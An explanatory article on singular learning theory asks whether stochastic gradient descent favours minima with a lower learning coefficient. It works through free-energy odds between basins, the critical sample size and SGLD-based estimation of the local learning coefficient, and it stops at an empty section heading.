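# Does SGD prefer minima with a lower learning coefficient?

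## The learning coefficient and the question about SGD

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training searches for parameter values at which the function's outputs match a set of examples. A large network usually has many such sets of values, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, stops at one of them.

According to a theorem in singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded, Bayesian updating concentrates probability around the parameters with the smallest *learning coefficient* among those that fit equally well. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of nearly-as-good parameters around a minimum shrinks as the allowed difference in fit approaches zero. The theorem does not cover SGD. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) calls it a central open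 question whether the same geometry predicts where gradient descent ends.

### A loss and its many minima

Write w for the full list of a network's d parameters, so that each possible network is one point in a d-dimensional space. A loss function gives every point a height, the average error of the network with those parameters. The *training loss* averages over the n examples at hand:

L_n(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

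Here f_w is the function the network computes, x_i and y_i are the input and desired output of example i, and ℓ is a measure of error such as the squared difference. The *population loss* L(w) is the expected error on a new example from the same source. Nobody can compute it exactly for real data, but the theory describes the shape of this loss, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet points out in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*.

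In an overparameterized network, one with more parameters than training examples, the minima that fit the data perfectly typically form a surface rather than isolated points. A perfect fit must satisfy one equation, f_w(x_i) = y_i, for each of the n examples. Each equation typically removes one dimension from the d-dimensional parameter space, leaving a surface of dimension d − n. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) proves that this surface is smooth and has that dimension for networks with smooth activation functions and one output number, provided a perfect fit exists and possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. Wide enough feedforward networks always have perfect fits. With a million parameters and ten thousand examples, these form a set of 990,000 dimensions.

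Symmetry also produces such sets, and it affects the population loss too. A ReLU hidden unit passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, so doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes how continuous symmetries of this kind turn a minimum into a connected set. Other ways to change the weights without changing the function exist only at particular parameters. Levine observes that if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the matrix before it can take any values. Murfet regards the first kind of freedom as rather boring because every ReLU network has it. The second kind varies from solution to solution, and the theory is mostly about that variation.

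The smallest useful example is a network with two weights, which multiplies its input by u and then by v. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies this network with targets equal to the input plus random noise. The population loss is (uv − 1)² + 1, so its minima are the points on the hyperbola uv = 1. These minima, such as (1, 1), (2, 1/2) and (10, 1/10), all compute the same function.

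In that example the hyperbola has two separate branches. Larger networks often have fewer gaps between minima than one might think. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review experiments in which curved paths of nearly constant low loss connected minima from different training runs.

### An SGD step and a Bayesian posterior

SGD starts from random parameters and repeats one small operation. It draws a random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch (the direction of steepest increase), and moves a short way in the opposite direction:

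w ← w − η · ∇L_batch(w)

The number η is the learning rate. The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average but differs from it on individual batches, and this difference is the gradient noise. A run's endpoint, the parameter at which it stops, can depend on the starting point, the learning rate and the noise. In the two-weight example, infinitely small noiseless steps on the population loss would stop wherever they first reached the hyperbola. Arditi and colleagues ran SGD with η = 0.01 and one example per batch, and their runs reached the hyperbola quickly, then moved slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

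A Bayesian posterior involves no path. It begins with a *prior* φ(w), a probability density that expresses how plausible each parameter is before any data. The update multiplies the prior by the probability that each parameter assigns to the observed data, then rescales so that the total is one. If the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, as it is for the common loss functions (up to constants), the posterior density is proportional to

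φ(w) · e^(−n·L_n(w))

The Bayesian posterior weights all parameters at once, according to how well they fit the data. Two minima with equal training loss and equal prior density have equal posterior density, so the region around one is more probable than the region around the other if it contains a larger volume of well-fitting parameters.

### Counting nearly-as-good parameters

Choose a region of parameter space and a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the region whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε). Watanabe showed that for a very wide class of losses (the real-analytic ones) the shrinking follows one law:

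V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The constant c is positive. The exponent λ, a positive rational number, is the learning coefficient, and m, a whole number between 1 and d, is its *multiplicity*. When λ is smaller, the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance does, and theorists call such minima more *degenerate*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, also interpret λ in bits. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the smaller set takes λ more bits.

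For example, the loss w² on the interval from −1 to 1 is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. This length is proportional to ε^(1/2), with no logarithmic factor, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

A regular bowl in d dimensions has the loss w₁² + … + w_d². The points with loss at most ε form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is a constant times ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Unequal curvatures turn the ball into an ellipsoid, which changes the constant but not the exponent. This is the case of classical statistics, in which every parameter contributes one half to λ.

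The third loss is a²b² on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1. Its zero set is the two axes, which cross at the origin. The loss is at most ε when |ab| ≤ √ε. In the quadrant where both are positive, b can run from 0 to 1 as long as a is below √ε, and from 0 to √ε/a after that. Adding up these lengths gives √ε + √ε · log(1/√ε), and the four quadrants together have area

4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε)

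For small ε the second term dominates. The exponent is 1/2 and the logarithm appears once, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas a bowl with the same two parameters has λ = d/2 = 1. The gap in actual area is large, and it widens as the tolerance tightens:

| Tolerance ε | Area for a² + b² | Area for a²b² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.224 | about 710 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 | about 10,000 |

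### One minimum at a time

So far λ has described a whole region, but comparing minima requires a value for each one. Lau and colleagues define this value, the *local learning coefficient*, as the exponent found by repeating the count inside a small ball around a single minimum. The ball must contain no point of lower loss. For the link with the posterior, it must also contain no equally good point that is more degenerate than the centre. For a²b², a point on an axis away from the crossing has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, because the good parameters there form a plain strip. At the crossing, λ is still 1/2 but m is 2. Multiplicity breaks this tie in λ because the logarithm gives the crossing the larger share of volume in the limit.

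λ can often be found by counting flat directions. In Murfet's example, the loss has ten variables but is a sum of only eight squares, so two directions are free and λ = 8/2 = 4. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) uses the term "minimally singular" for points of this kind, where λ is half the number of directions that lead off the level set.

Counting flat directions no longer determines λ where the loss rises more slowly than a square. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴. Its minima are again two crossing lines, and away from the crossing, each point on either line has exactly one direction along which the loss stays at zero. But the loss rises as a square away from the line w₁ = 0, where λ = 1/2, and as a fourth power away from the line w₂ = 0, where λ = 1/4. Two minima in one connected set, with the same loss and the same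 number of flat directions, can therefore differ in λ by a factor of two.

The learning coefficient λ also differs from curvature, which researchers measure with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, when they describe minima as flat or sharp. On the line w₂ = 0 just described, the Hessian is entirely zero, so it doesn't reflect the fourth power. On the hyperbola uv = 1, the Hessian varies while λ stays at 1/2. The Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 1/10), even though the function is the same at both points. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth invertible changes of variables never alter λ, whereas such changes can alter curvature. Some older measures of flatness also use the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is undefined if any eigenvalue is zero.

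Curvature can still matter more than λ at any tolerance met in practice, because λ describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero. For example, the one-parameter loss w⁴ is more degenerate than 0.0001·w², with λ = 1/4 rather than 1/2. But 0.0001·w² is so shallow that it has more good parameters at every tolerance above 0.00000001, and w⁴ has more only below that.

A more degenerate solution is not necessarily simpler in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that blends the identity function with a random lookup table, designed so that λ is 1/2 when the true function is the identity and 1/16 when it is the lookup table. The coefficient describes how much room a particular model has around a solution, and another model could give the identity the lower λ.

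The learning coefficient λ also depends on which loss is used. Cooper shows that at a typical perfect fit, the Hessian of the training loss has exactly n positive eigenvalues, one per example, and zeros in all other directions. In suitable coordinates the training loss is then a sum of n squares. Except for unusual data sets, its λ is therefore n/2 at every perfect fit and doesn't distinguish between them. The theory is about differences in λ for the population loss, and researchers have to estimate these from training data by sampling.

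### What it would mean for SGD to prefer low λ

For the posterior, the step from volume to selection is a theorem that follows from a formula for the total posterior weight of a region. As *Patterning* (2026) puts it, λ therefore determines which of several equal-loss algorithms the posterior favours. Nobody has proved such a theorem for SGD. Murfet says in the AXRP interview that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD training is not theoretically justified at this point. Lau and colleagues call the role of λ rigorous only for Bayesian learning, but suspect it holds for SGD too.

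There is some reason to suspect that SGD prefers minima with a lower learning coefficient. SGD is noisy, and a noisy process that wanders among good parameters might spend more time where there are more of them. Levine also points to work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD, along with many other optimizers, as an approximation to a single Bayesian update rule. But Huang and Deng stress that gradient noise varies with position and direction, so SGD need not settle into an equilibrium distribution like a posterior.

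The question matters in practice because two networks that fit the training data equally well can behave differently on new inputs, and the loss alone does not distinguish them. If the Bayesian theorem also held for SGD, it would predict which of the two SGD would find.

The question is whether, among minima with the same loss, SGD ends at those with smaller λ more often than we would expect under some other rule. "The same loss" can mean the same population loss, which is the cleanest case for the theory, or only the same training loss, which is what the experimenter sees at the end of a run.

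It is difficult to distinguish a preference for lower λ from other rules that could explain where SGD ends up. A run may end at a degenerate minimum because it started nearby, and gradient noise can favour some minima for reasons other than their λ. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) argues that, among global minima, SGD at a small learning rate favours those where the batch gradients fluctuate least. The runs of Arditi and colleagues on the hyperbola fit that rule exactly. The expected squared gradient there is 4(u² + v²), which is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two points where the runs ended. These points also have the lowest loss curvature on the hyperbola, so SGD did move to flatter minima, but it did not move to lower λ, because λ is 1/2 everywhere on the hyperbola.

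## What the free-energy formula predicts for minima of equal loss

For the Bayesian posterior, Watanabe's theorem turns a difference in λ into odds between two basins. The calculation starts from the total weight of a region W of parameter space, which is the unnormalised posterior density added up over the region:

Z_n(W) = ∫_W φ(w) · e^(−n·L_n(w)) dw

The *free energy* of the region is F_n(W) = −log Z_n(W), where log is the natural logarithm. A region with lower free energy is more probable. Let w* be the parameter in W with the lowest population loss (and the lowest λ, if several tie), and let λ and m be the local learning coefficient and multiplicity there. The theorem gives

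F_n(W) = n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + O(1)

The O(1) term covers every contribution that stays bounded as n grows. The first term measures misfit, and the second penalizes complexity. In a regular bowl, λ is d/2, and the first two terms then match the Bayesian information criterion, as Watanabe (2024) points out in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*. This criterion is a standard score for comparing statistical models, and it adds a penalty of (log n)/2 for each parameter.

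### Why the penalty is λ log n

The volume rule explains most of the formula. The excess loss of a parameter w is K(w) = L(w) − L(w*). If we ignore for now the difference between training and population loss, the factor e^(−n·L(w*)) comes out of the integral, leaving the integral of φ(w)·e^(−n·K(w)).

A parameter whose excess loss is 1/n keeps a factor 1/e, or 37%, of the weight it would have with a perfect score. At an excess loss of 10/n it keeps about 0.005%. So the integral roughly counts the parameters with excess loss below 1/n, and the volume rule with ε = 1/n gives that count as

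V(1/n) ≈ c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1)

The negative logarithm of this is λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n − log c, as in the theorem. When m = 1 and the prior is flat, the full integral, without the sharp cut-off at 1/n, is c·Γ(λ + 1)·n^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The cut-off therefore gets the power of n right and misses only a constant factor. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, describe λ as the rate at which additional data rule out parameters that no longer fit. Doubling the data halves the tolerance 1/n, and λ determines what fraction of the volume remains.

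The training loss also fluctuates around the population loss, and the theorem needs a condition to keep these fluctuations small. Levine states this condition as a bound on the variance of the difference between the log-probabilities that w* and w assign to one random example. The difference has mean K(w), and its variance must be at most a constant times K(w). Summed over n independent examples, it has mean n·K(w) and variance at most a constant times n·K(w). For the parameters that matter, those with K(w) near 1/n, both are of order one, so chance in the sample changes the integral only by a bounded factor. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* accordingly writes the leading part of the bounded term as a random variable that depends on the sample.

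### The odds between two basins

Let A and B be two basins, and write ΔL for the loss at the bottom of B minus the loss at the bottom of A, and likewise Δλ, Δm and Δc for the differences in λ, in m and in the bounded term. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log posterior odds:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = n·ΔL + Δλ·log n − Δm·log log n + Δc

A positive total favours A. *Patterning* gives the same expression with its last two terms merged into a remainder.

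When the losses are equal and the last two terms are negligible, the odds are n^Δλ. Suppose A's coefficient is lower by 5, as ten extra flat directions would produce in the simplest case. With 10,000 examples, the log odds are 5 × 9.21 = 46, so the posterior favours A by e^46, or about 10^20 to 1. Even a difference of 1/2, from one extra flat direction, gives odds of 100 to 1. A difference of one in multiplicity matters much less, multiplying the odds by log n, which is 9.2 here.

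These odds are enormous, but a small advantage in fit cancels them, because loss counts once per example and λ only through log n. With Δλ = 5:

| Examples n | Odds for A at equal loss | Loss advantage per example at which B draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^10 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 10^15 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 10^20 | 0.0046 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^30 | 0.000069 |

A classifier that raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 99% to 99.5% lowers its loss by 0.005 per example. With 10,000 examples, that would outweigh having a λ that is five units higher. An experiment that tests the effect of λ therefore has to match losses very closely, and even more closely for larger data sets.

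With more than two basins, the posterior adds up their weights. Watanabe shows that the free energy of K regions together lies between the lowest single free energy and that value minus log K. The best region dominates, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the contributions of the others as exponentially suppressed. But the log K term matters if one kind of solution has many separate copies. Together, a thousand equivalent basins have a free energy lower than that of a single one by log 1000, or about 6.9, which offsets a difference of 0.75 in λ at 10,000 examples.

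### The sample size at which the preference switches

A degenerate solution may fit slightly worse than a less degenerate one. The posterior then puts more probability near the degenerate solution when the sample size n is small, and more near the better-fitting one once n·|ΔL| exceeds Δλ·log n + Δc. The *critical sample size* is the n at which these two quantities are equal.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* works out a case and checks it by sampling. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the six, so each input has an arrow in the plane. In one solution, five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network leaves the sixth input unrepresented. In another, all six arrows form a hexagon. The pentagon has λ = 7 and loss 0.06874, the hexagon λ = 8.5 and loss 0.04819. The hexagon therefore gains 0.02055 per example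 and pays 1.5·log n. A further 2.75 counts against it because the prior, a standard normal distribution, gives less density to its larger weights. The switch comes where

0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.75

which is at n = 601. By the same figures, the pentagon is ahead by about 6 to 1 at 500 examples, the hexagon by about 6 to 1 at 700, and the hexagon by about 1,700 to 1 at 1,000.

To test the prediction, the researchers drew ten data sets at each sample size, sampled each posterior with a Markov chain method, and sorted the samples by shape. Hexagons began to outnumber pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence that an asymptotic formula can work at moderate n, though only for one tiny network whose λ values the researchers could derive by hand. They put little weight on the agreement below 400 examples, where their sorting became unreliable.

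Watanabe notes that the region with the lowest free energy, where the posterior concentrates, can differ from the region with the lowest generalisation error. Within one basin, the expected population loss of Bayesian prediction is approximately L(w*) + λ/n, with no logarithm. For the pentagon and hexagon, the more complex solution becomes the better predictor when 1.5/n falls below the loss difference of 0.02055, at about 73 examples. That is too few for the formula to be reliable, but in general there is a range of n over which the posterior still favours the simpler solution even though the more complex one would predict better.

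### What the bounded term hides

The O(1) term contains the prior density and the constant c from the volume rule. In a regular bowl, Levine's derivation gives it explicitly, up to sampling noise:

−log φ(w*) + ½·log det H − (d/2)·log 2π

Here H is the Hessian of the population loss at w*. Curvature, the older measure of flatness, enters the formula in a lower-order term than λ. Two bowls with the same dimension and equal loss also have the same λ, so their relative weight depends on curvature and the prior. All else equal, a bowl that is four times as curved in each of ten directions has 1/1,024 of the weight.

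A term that stays bounded as n grows can still be large. If two bowl-shaped minima have a million parameters and one is 1% more curved in every direction, their bounded terms differ by about 5,000. That is more than a hundred times the 46 that a five-unit difference in λ contributes at 10,000 examples. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the formula to Turing machines, also warns that the terms of order n, log n, log log n and 1 can compete in nontrivial ways.

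The bounded term can reverse the λ term's prediction, as with the quartic w⁴ (λ = 1/4) and the shallow parabola 0.0001·w² (λ = 1/2). At 10,000 examples, the λ term alone gives odds of 10 to 1 for the quartic, but integrating the posterior weight over w from −1 to 1 gives odds of about 8 to 1 for the parabola. The quartic is favored only above about 90 million examples.

The prior can have a similar effect. For the pentagon and hexagon, the prior term of 2.75 changes the odds by a factor of 16, and without it the switch would come at about 445 examples instead of 601. Halving the width of the prior quadruples the term and delays the switch to about 1,040. Watanabe argues that prior knowledge about the data cannot determine which prior to use for a network, because the network's individual parameters have no fixed meaning. He treats the prior as part of the model, and practitioners can tune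 the prior's settings by cross-validation and similar criteria. A prior that vanishes at the degenerate points can also change λ. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, vanishes there and makes λ at least d/2, so degenerate minima lose their advantage.

The bounded term is difficult to calculate for a real network. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) compares the usual approximations to the free energy and finds that they all have errors of constant order. A prediction based on λ is therefore safest when Δλ·log n is large compared with any plausible difference in curvature and prior.

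### Two meanings of equal loss

The theorem defines λ using the population loss and keeps the regions fixed as the number of examples grows. This matters because many experimenters want to compare a memorising solution with a generalising one, and although the two have the same training loss, the memorising solution has a higher population loss.

Suppose a memorising solution and a generalising solution both fit 10,000 training examples perfectly, but the memorising solution's expected loss on a fresh example is higher by 1. Adding 1,000 new examples moves the log odds by about 1,000 in favour of the generalising solution, because it fits them better. If Δλ is 5, the complexity term only moves from 46.1 to 46.5. The memorising solution therefore becomes less probable mainly because of the n·ΔL term, and λ has little effect. A large network may have other parameters that memorise all 11,000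 examples, but they lie elsewhere in parameter space. The formula doesn't apply to a basin that someone chooses afterwards for its fit to the sample.

Two solutions with equal population loss can compute different functions, and then their losses on individual examples differ. If the difference on one example has mean zero and standard deviation 1, the total difference over 10,000 examples has standard deviation 100. This random difference typically outweighs the 46 from λ, and it grows like √n while the λ term grows only like log n. The variance condition excludes such cases, and Watanabe notes that the free energy behaves differently without it. The prediction applies cleanly to solutions that agree on everything the data source can produce.

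Such solutions can still behave differently on other inputs. *Patterning* trains networks to classify strings of brackets. A network can classify the training data perfectly by checking either that the brackets nest or that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. If the source never produces a string on which these two rules disagree, their population losses are also equal, and λ can determine which one the formula favors.

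Comparing a memorising and a generalising solution at equal training loss requires another version of the formula, in which the training set is fixed and each parameter w has weight φ(w)·e^(−β·L_n(w)). Here β is an *inverse temperature*, and raising it makes the weight fall faster with loss. The same volume argument applies with β in place of n and the training loss in place of the population loss. At equal training loss, the log odds are Δλ·log β plus smaller terms, where λ is now the exponent of the training loss. Larsson (2026) describes this difference between his fixed-sample results and Watanabe's theory in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, and leaves a rigorous connection between them as an open problem.

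The second version seems closer to what SGD does, since SGD uses only a fixed training set. Its serious weakness is that in overparameterized networks of the kind Cooper studied, the training loss typically has λ = n/2 at every perfect fit, whether the fit memorises or generalises. Then Δλ is zero, and the bounded term determines which solution is favoured as β grows. At moderate β, directions in which the training loss rises very gently still count as nearly flat, so one solution can have much more low-loss volume around it than another even though their limiting exponents are equal.

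The two versions agree in some models. Watanabe lists the rule that if one loss is at most a constant times another, its λ is no larger. So the training and population losses have the same λ if each, measured from its minimum, is at most a constant times the other. This happens in a linear network with noise-free targets once the training inputs span the input space. The two values of λ can differ when a network can fit the training set in ways that do not generalise.

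Researchers do not always distinguish the two versions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses λ to rank basins with near-zero loss. It describes grokking, a delayed jump from memorising to generalising, as a move to a basin with lower λ. The original theorem alone does not justify that ranking, because a memorising basin has near-zero loss only on the training set. The paper attributes the timing of the move to the dynamics of optimisation.

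### Where SGD may depart from the posterior

The posterior assigns a probability to every basin, but a training run ends at a single point. For endpoints to follow the posterior odds, SGD would have to visit basins in proportion to their posterior probability, regardless of where it started. Gradient descent without noise doesn't do this, because each starting point leads to one endpoint. In the two-weight network with minima on uv = 1, infinitely small noiseless steps preserve the sign of u + v, so that sign determines which branch of the hyperbola the run reaches.

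Noise can let a run escape its starting basin, given enough time. For a process with constant noise, the expected wait typically grows exponentially with β times the height of the barrier in the loss. With β = 100 and a barrier of 0.5, the exponential factor is e^50. The pentagon and hexagon may be an example of such a long wait. With 1,000 training examples, the free-energy figures favour the hexagon by about 1,700 to 1, but *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* reports that none of its SGD runs on that many examples moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. The paper suggests that distance or a high barrier can block such a move, or that the move is just very unlikely at each step.

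The posterior also needs a prior, for which SGD has no exact counterpart. The random initialization sets where a run starts but, unlike a prior, does not keep pulling it towards likely parameters. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, comes closer. In Larsson's model it multiplies the weight given to a parameter w by e^(−γ|w|²/2), where γ is the strength of the decay. This factor has the shape of a normal prior. Without a prior or a similar factor, the posterior odds may not exist. On the hyperbola, for example, the band of parameters within a fixed tolerance has infinite area because the branches run to infinity.

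The link between gradient steps and the weight e^(−β·L_n(w)) is exact for the Langevin equation, an idealised process that combines infinitely small gradient steps with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. Larsson equates β in this model with one over the learning rate, for suitably scaled noise. With a learning rate of 0.01, β is 100 and a five-unit difference in λ gives log odds of 23, half of what the posterior gives with 10,000 examples. His methods do not carry over directly to SGD, whose noise varies in strength with position and direction.

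If a network trained with squared error matches every training example exactly, the gradient on every batch is zero. SGD then stops moving, whereas the Langevin process would keep moving. SGD remains noisy at the minima only if something prevents a perfect fit on each example, such as random errors in the targets, or if the experimenter adds noise.

The mathematics also requires a real-analytic loss, which ReLU networks generally do not have because the ReLU function has a kink at zero. Larsson says such models would need a separate theory.

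### Drift within a set and choice between basins

"SGD prefers low λ" can mean two different things, and the posterior doesn't separate them because it compares all parameters at once.

One claim is that after a run reaches a connected set of minima, it drifts along the set, at almost constant loss, towards places where λ is lower. An experimenter can test this by comparing λ early and late in individual runs. Larsson's theorem concerns this kind of drift when the noise is equally strong in all directions. The claim does not cover which connected set the run reaches.

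The other claim is about how often runs end in each of several separate basins. The experimenter trains many networks from independent random starts and counts the endpoints in each. If SGD prefers low λ, more runs should end in the more degenerate of two basins with equal loss. Drift may play no part, since a basin can get more runs simply because it attracts more of the starting points. A test therefore has to check whether λ predicts the counts better than the initialization does.

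Either claim could hold without the other. A run might always move to the most degenerate part of its connected set, while its starting point alone determines which set it reaches. Or more starting points might lead to degenerate basins than to less degenerate ones, with runs staying where they arrive.

The second claim also has a weak version, that SGD prefers the basin with lower λ, and a strong one, that its endpoints follow the posterior. Under the strong version, with 10,000 examples, practically every run would end in the basin whose λ is lower by 5, unless the bounded term cancelled that advantage. If only 70% of runs ended there, SGD would still show a preference, but the log odds would be 0.85, compared with the 46 that the λ term predicts.

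## Measuring the coefficient at the end of a training run

Testing either claim requires a value of λ at the end of a real training run. Nobody can directly measure the volume of parameters within ε of the minimal loss in a million dimensions, and exact derivations exist for only a few kinds of network. Researchers therefore use an estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced. It applies controlled random perturbations to the trained parameters and records how much the loss rises. Around a more degenerate minimum, more perturbations leave the loss nearly unchanged, so the loss rises less on average.

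### The estimator step by step

The procedure starts at the endpoint w* and samples parameters from a probability density proportional to

e^(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

The first term favours parameters with low training loss. Here the inverse temperature β multiplies the total loss n·L_n, so nβ plays the role that β alone had in Larsson's model. A β below 1 flattens, or "tempers", the posterior. The second term is a quadratic pull towards w* with strength γ. It replaces the small ball in the definition of the local learning coefficient, because a smooth pull is easier for a sampler to handle than a hard boundary.

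Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to gradient steps:

w ← w − (ε/2)·[nβ·∇L_batch(w) + γ·(w − w*)] + noise

In this formula ε is the step size, and the noise has variance ε in every coordinate. The experimenter discards the early steps, averages the loss over the rest, and computes

λ̂ = nβ·[average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)]

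This number is the coefficient estimate.

The factor nβ follows from the volume rule. If we ignore the pull and take m = 1, the total weight around w* is proportional to e^(−nβ·L_n(w*))·(nβ)^(−λ). The average loss is the derivative of its negative logarithm with respect to nβ, which is L_n(w*) + λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess over L_n(w*) by nβ therefore gives λ. For the loss w², the excess is 1/(2nβ), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴, it is 1/(4nβ), so λ = 1/4.

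A multiplicity m above 1 biases the estimate of λ downwards. Cullen and colleagues derive a correction of about (m − 1)/log(nβ), which shrinks very slowly as nβ grows. For example, the minima of a²b² form two crossing lines, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and even perfect sampling at nβ = 1,000 would give an estimate of about 0.39. Cullen and colleagues suggest estimating λ at several temperatures, plotting the estimates against 1/log(nβ), and extrapolating to where 1/log(nβ) is zero.

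### Choosing the settings

The usual inverse temperature is β = 1/log n. At that value, the average of n·L_n is approximately n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n, which is the leading part of the free energy, so a single sampling run estimates the quantity that determines posterior odds. Watanabe proved this for the posterior as a whole, and also proved that the estimate is unbiased in the limit of large n. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates his theorem for the local estimator. If the network can represent the true function exactly, the variance due to the random choice of data is at most about λ/(2·log n). For λ = 1,000 and a million examples, the standard deviation could be as high as 6, which is more than the five-unit difference that produced the enormous odds calculated earlier.

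At this temperature the sampler moves some distance from the minimum. With 10,000 examples, β is 0.109 and nβ is 1,086, so samples around a minimum w* with λ = 100 have an average loss 0.09 higher than the loss at w*. The estimate therefore describes the landscape at about that height, not in the limit that defines λ.

The pull strength γ also sets a scale. Take a direction in which the loss rises as h·x²/2, where h is the curvature and x the distance from w*. Its true contribution to λ is 1/2. Under the pull, the estimator returns

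½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

Directions with curvature well above γ/(nβ) count almost fully towards the estimate, and directions with curvature well below it count as flat. Increasing γ therefore lowers the estimate, and the estimate depends on curvature even though λ does not. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) treats the radius of the sampled neighbourhood as the scale of the measurement, because changing the radius changes what is measured. It treats chain length as a consistency check, because a longer chain should give the same answer.

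Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for most of their experiments and γ = 100 for two. They conjecture that sampling with the quadratic pull recovers the same λ as sampling inside a ball, under conditions on γ that they leave for future work. Cullen and colleagues prefer to raise nβ before adding any pull, because the pull alters the distribution.

Lau and colleagues found that the step size ε was the most important setting. Steps that are too small keep the chain near its start, which makes the estimate too low. Steps that are too large cause numerical errors that make the estimate too high or make the chain diverge. To detect these errors, they use the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, an exact sampling method that accepts each proposed step with a calculated probability. They calculate this probability without rejecting any steps, and aim for an average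 between 0.90 and 0.95. A lower average means the steps should be smaller.

A chain begins at w*, usually the lowest point nearby, so its loss climbs for a while before levelling off. Stopping before it levels off makes the estimate too low, and Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss can mean the estimate is far too low. They discarded the first 90% of each chain in their main experiments. Running several chains from the same endpoint shows how stable the estimate is, and Cullen and colleagues say four to eight is typical.

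### Calibration on deep linear networks

A deep linear network computes a linear function by multiplying its input by several weight matrices in turn. Many combinations of matrices give the same product, so the network's minima are highly degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its exact λ, which makes it the most realistic kind of network on which anyone has checked the estimator.

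Lau and colleagues generated random networks of six sizes. They chose a true set of weights for each, reduced the rank of about half the matrices, and used the resulting networks to create training data.

| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Hidden layers | Layer widths | Step size ε | SGLD steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
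| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

The estimates followed the exact values at every size, both at the true weights and at weights that SGD found in 50,000 steps. The second result matters because the estimator reused the data that SGD had trained on. The paper plots the relative errors without giving an average. Fewer networks appear at the larger sizes, partly because some chains diverged.

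Furman and Lau note that Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all the global minima of a network, but the experiment estimates λ at one randomly chosen minimum. They expect the two values to be close but do not know whether they are.

The calibration also compares different networks, whose coefficients range over several orders of magnitude. A test of whether SGD prefers lower coefficients has to compare minima of the same network, and their coefficients may differ by only a few units. A 2% error on a coefficient of 1,000 is 20 units, which would be hard to see on a plot of this range but could reverse the order of two minima.

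The check for nonlinear networks is weaker. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with the exact method, which uses the whole data set for every gradient, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units. The two methods agreed almost exactly for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so using batches made almost no difference there. But the true λ for that network is unknown, and the agreement doesn't show that either method found it.

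Lau and colleagues also tested whether the estimate, like λ itself, stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the network's function. They multiplied the weights of one ReLU layer by a factor and divided the next layer's weights by the same factor, which they varied over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same, but only because they used the known factor to adjust the sampler's step size in each layer by hand. Without that correction, the sampler would have needed impractically small steps.

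### What the benchmark of samplers found

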